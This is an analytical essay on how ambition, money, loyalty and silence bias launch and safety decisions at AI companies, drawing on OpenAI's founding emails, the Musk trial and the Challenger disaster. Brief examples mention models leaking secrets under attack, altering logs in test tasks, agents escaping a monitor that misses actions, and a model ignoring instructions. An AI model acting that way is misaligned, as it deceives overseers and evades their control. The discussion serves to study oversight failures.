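If the lead's self-worth rests on the model, the lead may take the report as a personal judgement. Crocker, Sommers and Luhtanen (2002) followed 32 university students applying to graduate school and found that their self-esteem rose on days when a programme accepted them and fell on days when one rejected them. The swings were larger in students who based their self-worth on academic success. A sample this small is only suggestive, and the study doesn't show that people hurt by bad news go on to judge the evidence badly.

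Psychologists call that second step self-justification. *Vicarious entrapment*, a study of how people become tied to other people's failing decisions, gives the usual account. People want to see themselves positively, and news that their choice has failed threatens this, so they put more into the choice, hoping to prove it right.

The lead might respond by asking how experienced the evaluator is, or by pointing out that nobody would word a request that way. Both responses are fair, and the lead may know better than anyone whether the attack is realistic. If the lead raised no such doubts when the same evaluator reported good news, though, they may be reacting defensively. Leaving the lead out of the discussion would avoid that, but it would also exclude the person most likely to know why the model leaked.

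### Escalation of commitment

The lead may also ask for four more engineers to patch the memory when the sensible choice is to remove it. That would be escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they were responsible for choosing it. The idea goes back to an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

Staw asked business students to imagine running the finances of a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that somebody else had already chosen. Half of each group then learned that, over the next five years, the chosen division had improved and the other had declined. The rest learned the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

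Students who had picked a division themselves and then got bad news gave that division 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who had picked one and got good news gave it 46.0 per cent, or about $9.2 million. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) report these figures in *Escalation Bias*, and say the pattern was weaker among students who had inherited the decision.

Later researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's result. Singer and Singer repeated the condition in which his effect was strongest and found that people put back only 46 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues got the original materials from Staw and ran seven comparisons with MBA students and undergraduates, changing the topic from research to advertising or product design. In five of the seven, people who got bad news put back slightly less than people who got good news.

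| Study (only people who made the first choice) | Participants | Put back after bad news | Put back after good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer | 96 | 46% | Not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, average of seven comparisons | 365 | 54.1% | 55.2% |

In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) reused Staw's text with 365 Polish-speaking participants. They gave more money to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. It left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, which might strengthen commitment. However, Armstrong and colleagues kept that step and still found no effect.

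Other results are more favourable to Staw. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for his result. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), an economics experiment, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. FORRT's register of replications lists another study, from 2022, as mixed in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*.

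Staw's original experiment showed that responsibility changed people's decisions, but not that it made them worse. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that the students did not have enough information to work out which division was the better investment. Research often loses money for years before it pays off, so someone could sensibly put more into a division that was doing badly.

Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but nobody has established which. The team lead's situation might encourage it, since the lead chose the design, has defended it in front of colleagues and would lose something by dropping it. But a lead who asks for four more engineers may be right that the memory is fixable. Escalation also would not always favour an early launch. A lead who is more committed to the memory than to the date might spend the full six weeks repairing it, and users would be safer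 in the meantime than if the model had launched on time.

One remedy is to let somebody else make the second decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. The high turnover among AI researchers might help a little, because a new lead has no need to defend a predecessor's design. But Axios stressed that turnover also interrupts projects and loses knowledge, and these harms seem likely to outweigh the benefit. *Vicarious entrapment* also found that people who felt connected to the first decision-maker, for example because they had imagined that person's thoughts and feelings, put more into the failing choice. A close friend from the next team is therefore a poor replacement.

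### A stake in the answer

Money can change how the lead reads the evidence. The best demonstration is *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), which used the record of a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. Students worked in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and one as the driver, and tried to agree on a settlement. Both knew they had read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each privately predicted what the judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair.

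Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. The motorcyclists in these pairs predicted an award about $18,600 higher than the drivers did, and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Other pairs read the testimony before they learned their roles. Their predictions differed by about $6,900, and only 6 per cent failed to settle.

Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard once the negotiation began, so tough bargaining alone does not explain the difference. People who already know their side seem to notice and remember the points that help it, and they then sincerely expect a judge to agree.

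This result has held up better than Staw's. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results, reported in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had earlier found that the more biased negotiators were about what was fair, the longer their costly strikes lasted. Legal training doesn't seem to remove this bias. Stark and Milyavsky summarised earlier work as showing that lawyers and law students, on average, make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client.

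The team lead is like a student who knew the role before opening the file, but has known it for years. When reading the evaluator's report, the lead will easily recall that real users never word requests so strangely, but may have to try harder to recall that attackers share their tricks online.

If a six-week delay lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, it would cost the lead $80,000 on paper. A scandal over leaked secrets that lowered the company's value by 20 per cent would cost the lead $1.6 million. A selfish but unbiased lead should therefore want the delay if it reduced the chance of such a scandal by more than 5 percentage points, because 5 per cent of $1.6 million is $80,000. If the true reduction is 8 points, waiting is in the lead's financial interest.

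The lead, who would love to launch on time, settles on 2 points instead of 8 through motivated reasoning, and then recommends a launch that is bad for both users and the lead's own wealth. So large shareholdings do not always encourage haste, and a company can't predict someone's recommendation from their shareholdings alone. Timing also matters, because a lead who could sell shares next month, after a stock-market listing, has less reason to worry about a scandal next year.

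The lead's bias could be larger than that of the students in the experiment, who argued over modest sums for an afternoon, because the lead has a fortune at stake. It could also be smaller, because the lead will have to live with the consequences of a bad launch and has colleagues who can object. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) found that people became less biased when they had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Somebody at the company could ask the lead to do the same before making a recommendation.

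No outsider has documented this route at an AI company. People rarely write down how money figures in their thinking, but Greg Brockman did in a journal that later became court evidence.

### "Technically sweet"

The lead might not be thinking about money or reputation. Giving a model a good memory is a hard and interesting problem, and people could spend ten days on a clever patch without anyone asking whether the product should have a memory.

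Scientists usually describe this temptation in the words of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. In April 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, he testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", "you go ahead and do it", and argue about its use after the technical problem is solved. The transcript in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) shows that he was mainly explaining how his advice on the hydrogen bomb had changed, although people often take the remark as a confession about the atomic bomb. He did add that the atomic bomb had gone the same way.

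In October 1949 a government advisory committee led by Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The design its members had in mind was uncertain and looked like poor value, but Oppenheimer insisted that they objected mainly because "we did not like the weapon", not because they thought it impossible to build. By 1951 physicists had a much better design. Oppenheimer testified that if the committee had known about it in 1949, he could not easily imagine its report having the same tone. The committee kept advising on the hydrogen bomb but never raised the moral and political objections again.

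This testimony describes how an elegant solution can stop people asking a question they had thought important. But it is one man's memory, given several years later at a hearing where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him, so he had a reason to make that opposition sound less firm. He also gave a different explanation at the hearing, that the United States probably had no way to stop the Soviet Union from developing the weapon. That is closer to reasoning about an arms race than to curiosity. He was also not at all sure that his colleagues would agree with him about the report.

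*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conference at which Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". For years he also paraphrased Oppenheimer when people asked him this question. *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reports that he had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer by the time he left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

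Hinton's view of the danger changed between 2015 and 2023. In 2015 he did not expect AI before 2070, so he was weighing the pleasure of discovery against a harm that seemed half a century away. In 2023 he told Metz that large models might in some ways already be better than the brain, and that the pace of progress was frightening. His case supports the idea that a fascinating problem can outweigh a distant risk. It is weaker evidence on whether fascination also outweighs a close one, because although he had left by then, he was 75 and had much less to prove than most researchers.

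Safety work has interesting problems too, such as working out why a model reveals secrets in 6 conversations but not in the other 114. An engineer who can't stop thinking about that problem may find a flaw that a more businesslike colleague would have let pass.

### People who gave up money or position

Money and prestige do not always control people's judgement, since several people have walked away from them over safety. Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth because he would not sign the company's exit agreement, though OpenAI later said it would not take them away. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a launch, but they would still keep a fortune, and it does not reduce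 their influence or standing.

Not every refusal of money is evidence of this kind. In 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, mostly with offers of $200 million to $500 million over several years, and that none had accepted. They already had shares in a fashionable start-up and worked with people they admired, so they gave up less by staying than it seemed. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the lab, joined Meta that October.

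Anthropic's success in hiring is similarly hard to interpret. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracted some of those who moved, but by then the company was also a prestigious place to work, and its shares were rising rapidly in value.

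The resignations show that a large stake doesn't decide everyone's judgement, but not how many people with similar stakes saw similar evidence and persuaded themselves that it was fine, since those people had no reason to say so publicly.

Pride might also favour safety, depending on what people are proud of. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss coins in private and report the results, offering money for each winning toss. Those first asked about their jobs reported winning 58 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those asked about everyday life. Thinking of themselves as bankers apparently made some of them less honest. But Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) did not find this effect when they ran the experiment with bankers in other parts of the world. So the effect of a professional identity seems to vary, and may depend a good deal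 on what people in a particular workplace admire.

Pride is likely to push a team lead towards launching if colleagues at the company mostly admire leaderboard scores, but if they admire people who find flaws in their own work, the lead might tell everyone about the leak before the evaluator does. Evaluators have pride too, and one whose reputation depends on finding alarming behaviour could make 6 leaks in 120 attempts sound worse than they are.

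## Ambition and distrust among OpenAI's founders

Greg Brockman's journal became public because of a lawsuit. Brockman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk gave about $38 million to OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. He also accused Microsoft, a major investor, of helping them. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too and was trying to slow down a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

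In a motion to avoid a trial, OpenAI (2025) contested claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers still sent the case to trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified. Jurors also watched video testimony from Mira Murati and from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

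By the end, the jury had only the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims to decide, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. On 18 May its nine members took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the case, and they found he had known about the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the court never ruled on whether the founders had broken a promise.

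### Fear of Google and of Demis Hassabis

Many of the founders' early emails are available because OpenAI (2024) published them to defend itself. In February 2016, two months after the company's launch, Musk wrote that the chance of Google's DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year and would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In the earlier worked example about a rival's launch, following this advice would mean deliberately setting p too high. But Musk was mainly urging his colleagues to hire better people, and overestimating a rival does less harm in hiring than in deciding how long to test a model.

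The founders also feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. In September 2017 Sutskever reminded Musk of Musk's own worry that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and wrote that he and Brockman shared it. Sutskever gave no evidence that Hassabis wanted one.

That July, Sutskever had explained to Musk and Brockman why OpenAI needed more hardware. He argued that breakthroughs came from experiments that took seven to ten days, because researchers lose track of longer ones, so what they could discover depended on how many chips they had. He estimated that Google Brain, another Google laboratory, had about 100,000 chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. Nine days later, Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and suggested it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and proposed combining AI research and hardware in a for-profit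 company from 2018.

Fear of competitors therefore came before the decision to seek far more money, but Sutskever's technical argument could have led someone without that fear to the same decision. If progress depended on large experiments, 600 chips would not have been enough even without a rival. But the argument doesn't explain why he also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage", because doing good research wouldn't in itself require having more chips than everyone else.

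The founders wanted to make sure that OpenAI would be among the organisations that later made decisions about the safety of particular systems, but none of this was itself such a decision. Altman had made a more direct safety proposal in November 2015, when he suggested that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied about the corporate structure and did not mention this rule.

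### The dispute over Musk's control

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. On 4 September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 per cent.

About a week later, Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. His directors would have a third of the votes on a board of 12 and a quarter on a board of 16.

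Musk's terms did not guarantee that the board would grow. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so his four directors could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority of four to three. In the same email he wrote that he was "super tired" and didn't want to overcomplicate things. But he had insisted on majority ownership the week before, so he would probably have asked for control even if he had been rested.

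On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. He objected that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He wrote that he and Brockman had not raised this earlier "because we were afraid to". They had worried about harming the relationship and losing Musk and Altman as partners. They had also let the idea of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, so they had not pressed the issue of control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

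Few public documents come closer to showing that a pressure changed an important decision. The people who had kept quiet wrote the email during the negotiation and named what had influenced them. Once they noticed that influence, they changed their position, although the facts were much the same. However, the shares were partly an ordinary incentive, since even a calm founder might accept someone else's control in return for a fortune. The senders may also have exaggerated their own faults to make their criticism of a powerful partner easier to accept.

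Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman as well. They did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, noted that his stated reasons had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also credited him with holding firm on control, an issue they had been ready to sweep "under the rug".

Musk answered nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote, and he refused to keep funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. At the trial, he said they had gone back on an agreement and really wanted as many shares as possible, Bloomberg reported. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only at first but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested it might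 pass to his children. Altman also testified that he had wanted to "stand up for Greg and Ilya" over their share of the equity, so control of AGI was not his only concern.

Much of this resembles an ordinary quarrel over a start-up. Musk was providing most of the money and wanted control in return, while the people doing the daily work thought they deserved more. The others rejected his terms, and he left the board in February 2018. The founders were deciding who would later choose whether to release a dangerous model. Nobody faced that choice yet, since OpenAI's best-known achievement that year was a program that played a video game, but settling who would make it may have mattered more for safety than any test they could have run at the time.

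### Brockman's journal

In a 2017 journal entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Just after this, according to Tom's Hardware, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In a pretrial deposition, Brockman said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that his stake was worth almost $30 billion by the time of the trial.

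The passages about right and wrong come from an entry of 6 November 2017, which OpenAI quoted at length in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). By then Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time. They doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and expected Musk to build a competitor at Tesla.

Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He was "not feeling so great about all of this" and wrote that "the true answer is that we want [Musk] out". He thought they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to complain, "correctly", that they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. Later in the entry he decided that it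 would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, which he called "pretty morally bankrupt".

These journal notes helped Musk get his trial. In September 2017 Zilis had told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), the judge cited both that message and the journal when she let the fraud claims go ahead. Finviz's *The Idea Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* quotes her as writing that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive".

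Brockman testified that his journal was a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of what he did or felt. He said that discussing it in court was "very painful" but that he was not ashamed of it, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026). Xu Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman also said he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

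OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had taken passages out of context. It said Brockman was explaining that he and Sutskever should not accept Musk's terms because it would be deceptive to promise loyalty to the nonprofit and then leave it. Since they did not accept the terms, they never made that false promise.

OpenAI's reading of that passage is more convincing. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that Brockman had called the commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", but he had written only that it would become a lie if they made the commitment and then broke it. In the "morally bankrupt" passage, he was also giving a reason against doing something. His remark that Musk's complaint would be correct is harder to explain away. OpenAI answered that he and Sutskever had told Musk and his key staff that they preferred a b-corp. But Tom's Hardware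 noted that the company's response did not address the passage about $1 billion.

Besides money and guilt, the entry shows rivalry with Musk, who had told them that raising the money would be extremely hard. Brockman wrote that if they managed it, they would show Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

Over the next few months they did not remove Musk, and they tried to raise money as a nonprofit. In March 2019, a year after he left, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. The need for capital explains this decision well. The founders thought they would eventually need $10 billion, and Musk gave less than half of 1 per cent of that in total. In December 2018 he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough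 money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

The need for capital does less to explain why the founders' own stakes became so large. Shares do help a company keep its staff, and in January 2018 Brockman reported that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. But the founders would have favoured a for-profit company whether they wanted to be rich or only wanted to build AGI, so the 2019 decision doesn't show which motive was stronger.

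The new structure affected safety by determining who could overrule whom. In October 2022, a draft reply to Musk described the board as able to "cancel all equity if needed for safety". On paper, the directors could put safety ahead of every employee's financial interests.

Brockman also wrote to Musk about safety in January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he argued, and he promised to put increasing effort into safety. He wrote in the same email that he thought OpenAI was on course to solve it, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In 2026 Pachocki admitted that no lab had solved alignment well enough, which suggests how optimistic Brockman's estimate was. Brockman was trying to keep Musk involved at the time, so he had a reason to sound confident, though he may also have believed what he wrote.

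### The attempt to remove Altman

In November 2023, some of OpenAI's leaders no longer trusted Altman. Sutskever, then chief scientist, had been considering removing him for at least a year. In his October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. After he talked to the three independent directors (Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley), either the directors as a group or D'Angelo alone asked him for screenshots to support what he had told them.

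Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever named other people who could have confirmed or denied what she told him, but he spoke to none of those he was asked about in the deposition, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. This failure to check mattered most in the part of the memo about safety, where one section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the DSB, the board that reviewed new models, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted under questioning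 that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had been for or against it, though he had thought he knew at the time.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Altman rejected this description.

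Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. Distrust may have contributed, because people who expect a chief executive to stop them have a reason not to question his colleagues. This is an inference, not a reason Sutskever gave. The dismissal also has a simple legal explanation, since directors can hardly oversee a chief executive whose statements they can't believe. Whether they had good reason to disbelieve Altman depends on accusations they had not fully checked.

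Nadella offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and most of them threatened to quit. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be against its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity could in principle serve that purpose by shutting down. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but that weekend his answer was "definitely 'No'".

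The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that the others were much more supportive than he was. When a lawyer asked why he had opposed it, he answered, "I just didn't want to." That sounds more like attachment to the company he had helped found than a judgement about safety, though he may not have wanted to give the lawyer his reasons.

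Sutskever then signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). Altman was back five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board.

Sutskever had a lot of money at stake. His shares were worth about $7 billion by the trial, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, though he said he had not been worried about losing them that weekend. He also had a good strategic reason to reverse course. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit's directors would have overseen an almost empty company while the same people built AI where the directors had no authority. Somebody who cared only about keeping a nonprofit in charge could have signed the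 letter calmly. The threats to quit were also important new information, so his change of mind is weak evidence that fear distorted his judgement.

Altman described his own feelings more openly. He told the court that he had been "very angry and hurt and upset" and had felt "an incredible betrayal", California Insider reported. He also said he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft.

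OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. That fits Toner's testimony fairly well. Apart from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, the crisis was mainly about who would run OpenAI and whether the board could overrule them. It probably still affected later safety decisions, because future directors now know that the staff and a large investor may be able to reverse the dismissal of a chief executive.

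### How far to trust the exhibits

In their legal dispute, Musk and OpenAI both quoted selectively to help their case. Musk's lawyers wrote that in a 2017 call he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI published fuller notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a b-corp or an ordinary company. But OpenAI also omitted part of the journal entry it published to correct him. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer complained that Musk's side had provided exhibits with passages already highlighted.

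Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman about a settlement. Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against individuals, and Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the exchange from the jury because it was part of a settlement negotiation.

Brockman's journal is good evidence of what he thought, but much weaker evidence that those thoughts influenced his decisions, because people often write down a thought to examine it, and sometimes to reject it. The emails are closer to the decisions, since the founders used them to make and refuse offers, but each writer also wanted something from the reader.

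All of this evidence comes from one company, and much of it from a time when that company had about 55 employees. No lawsuit has made the private papers of Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's founders public in the same way, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's founders were more ambitious and distrustful than their counterparts or only better documented.

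## Loyalty, silence and public dissent

In their 2017 email to Musk, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that fear had kept them from objecting to his terms. They were co-founders, and he could not easily have replaced them. A junior engineer who notices a risk at a frontier AI company has much less power and more reason to keep quiet.

Suppose an engineer finds, a week before a launch, that the software monitoring the company's AI agents misses about one action in fifty. Reporting this could annoy the managers who decide on promotions. *Employee Voice*, a review of research on speaking up at work, describes "defensive silence", in which people say nothing because they fear harming their careers or losing their colleagues' support.

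The engineer may also feel loyal to the friend who built the monitor and would have to explain the gap. Someone who joined the company because it seemed more careful than its rivals may worry that a delay would help a less careful company.

Speaking up may also seem useless, because a colleague reported a similar gap last month and nobody fixed it. Hospital staff who witness unsafe behaviour come to share a view of when speaking up is worthwhile, based partly on how fairly they expect their employer to treat them, according to *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*.

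People can also mistake silence for agreement. Suppose eight people attend the launch meeting and five have doubts about the monitor, but each of the five will object only after somebody else has. Nobody objects, and each of the five leaves thinking nobody else had doubts. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. If one of the five had been willing to object first, the other four would have objected too.

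Fear of losing a promotion is largely a response to an incentive, since a calm person would weigh that risk too. But people can also stay silent because they misjudge what their colleagues think, even when nobody would have punished them for speaking.

### Psychological safety

Much of the research on who speaks up at work builds on Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can raise problems without being punished or humiliated. Edmondson watched meetings and interviewed staff at a furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, then surveyed 427 members of 51 teams. Two or three managers from outside each team separately rated how well it learned and performed.

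Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, admitting mistakes and trying new methods. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the paper, reports that psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in how much learning the teams reported, and 35 per cent of the variation in the outside managers' ratings of it. The lower figure is more trustworthy because team members rated both safety and learning for the higher one, and someone in a good mood may rate everything favourably. Managers also gave higher performance ratings to the teams that learned more.

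Three of the teams had the same design and resources but scored 3.9, 5.0 and 5.9 on psychological safety. A member of the lowest-scoring team said the leader did not want to know when things were going badly. Members of a team that stained furniture had once looked for faults to hold against one another, but by the time of the study they thanked anyone who pointed out a drip on a finished part.

The study covered one company at one point in time, so it can't show that feeling safe made the teams learn. Perhaps people relax about mistakes once their team is doing well. According to *Weaponizing the Appraisal*, Frazier and colleagues later pooled 136 studies and found that psychological safety was a robust predictor of how well organisations do. Pooling correlations doesn't settle which came first either.

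Edmondson also distinguished psychological safety from closeness, because a close-knit team can suppress disagreement. The distinction matters for AI companies, where many staff are friends and share a strong sense of mission. An evaluator may trust every colleague and still not want to be the one who raises a problem before a launch.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Sometimes people say nothing because they no longer see a problem. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group departs slightly from its own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Her book is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

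Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Engineers at NASA and at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, investigated, concluded that they understood the cause and judged the damage small enough to accept. When later flights came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule.

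The evening before Challenger's launch, with very cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joints on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers on the conference call challenged their data. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled the engineers and returned to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites had not heard the engineers arguing in private, so they could easily take silence for agreement.

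Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. Even if every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The earlier successes therefore did little to show that the risk was small.

Something similar could happen at an AI company. Suppose the model alters logs in 3 of 200 test tasks, the team blames odd wording in the tasks, and the launch goes well. When the next model alters logs in 6 of 200, the team may treat it as a known issue. The escapes of OpenAI's agents in 2026 went on for several months, which would have given staff time to get used to them. But to show that this happened, an investigator would need records of staff noticing early escapes and explaining them away.

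The comparison is poor in other ways. NASA drifted from an engineering standard it had already set, while AI companies are still writing theirs, so it is hard to say that anyone has departed from them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, recalled in their October 2026 letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

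A record of safe releases should reassure AI developers even less than a record of safe launches should have reassured NASA, because NASA flew much the same booster each time, while every new AI model differs from the last.

OpenAI did treat some faults as abnormal. It paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and it cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

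### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (main passage quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Piper thought this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

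Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have existed. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may have signed them without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement promise and told them it would not cancel any vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

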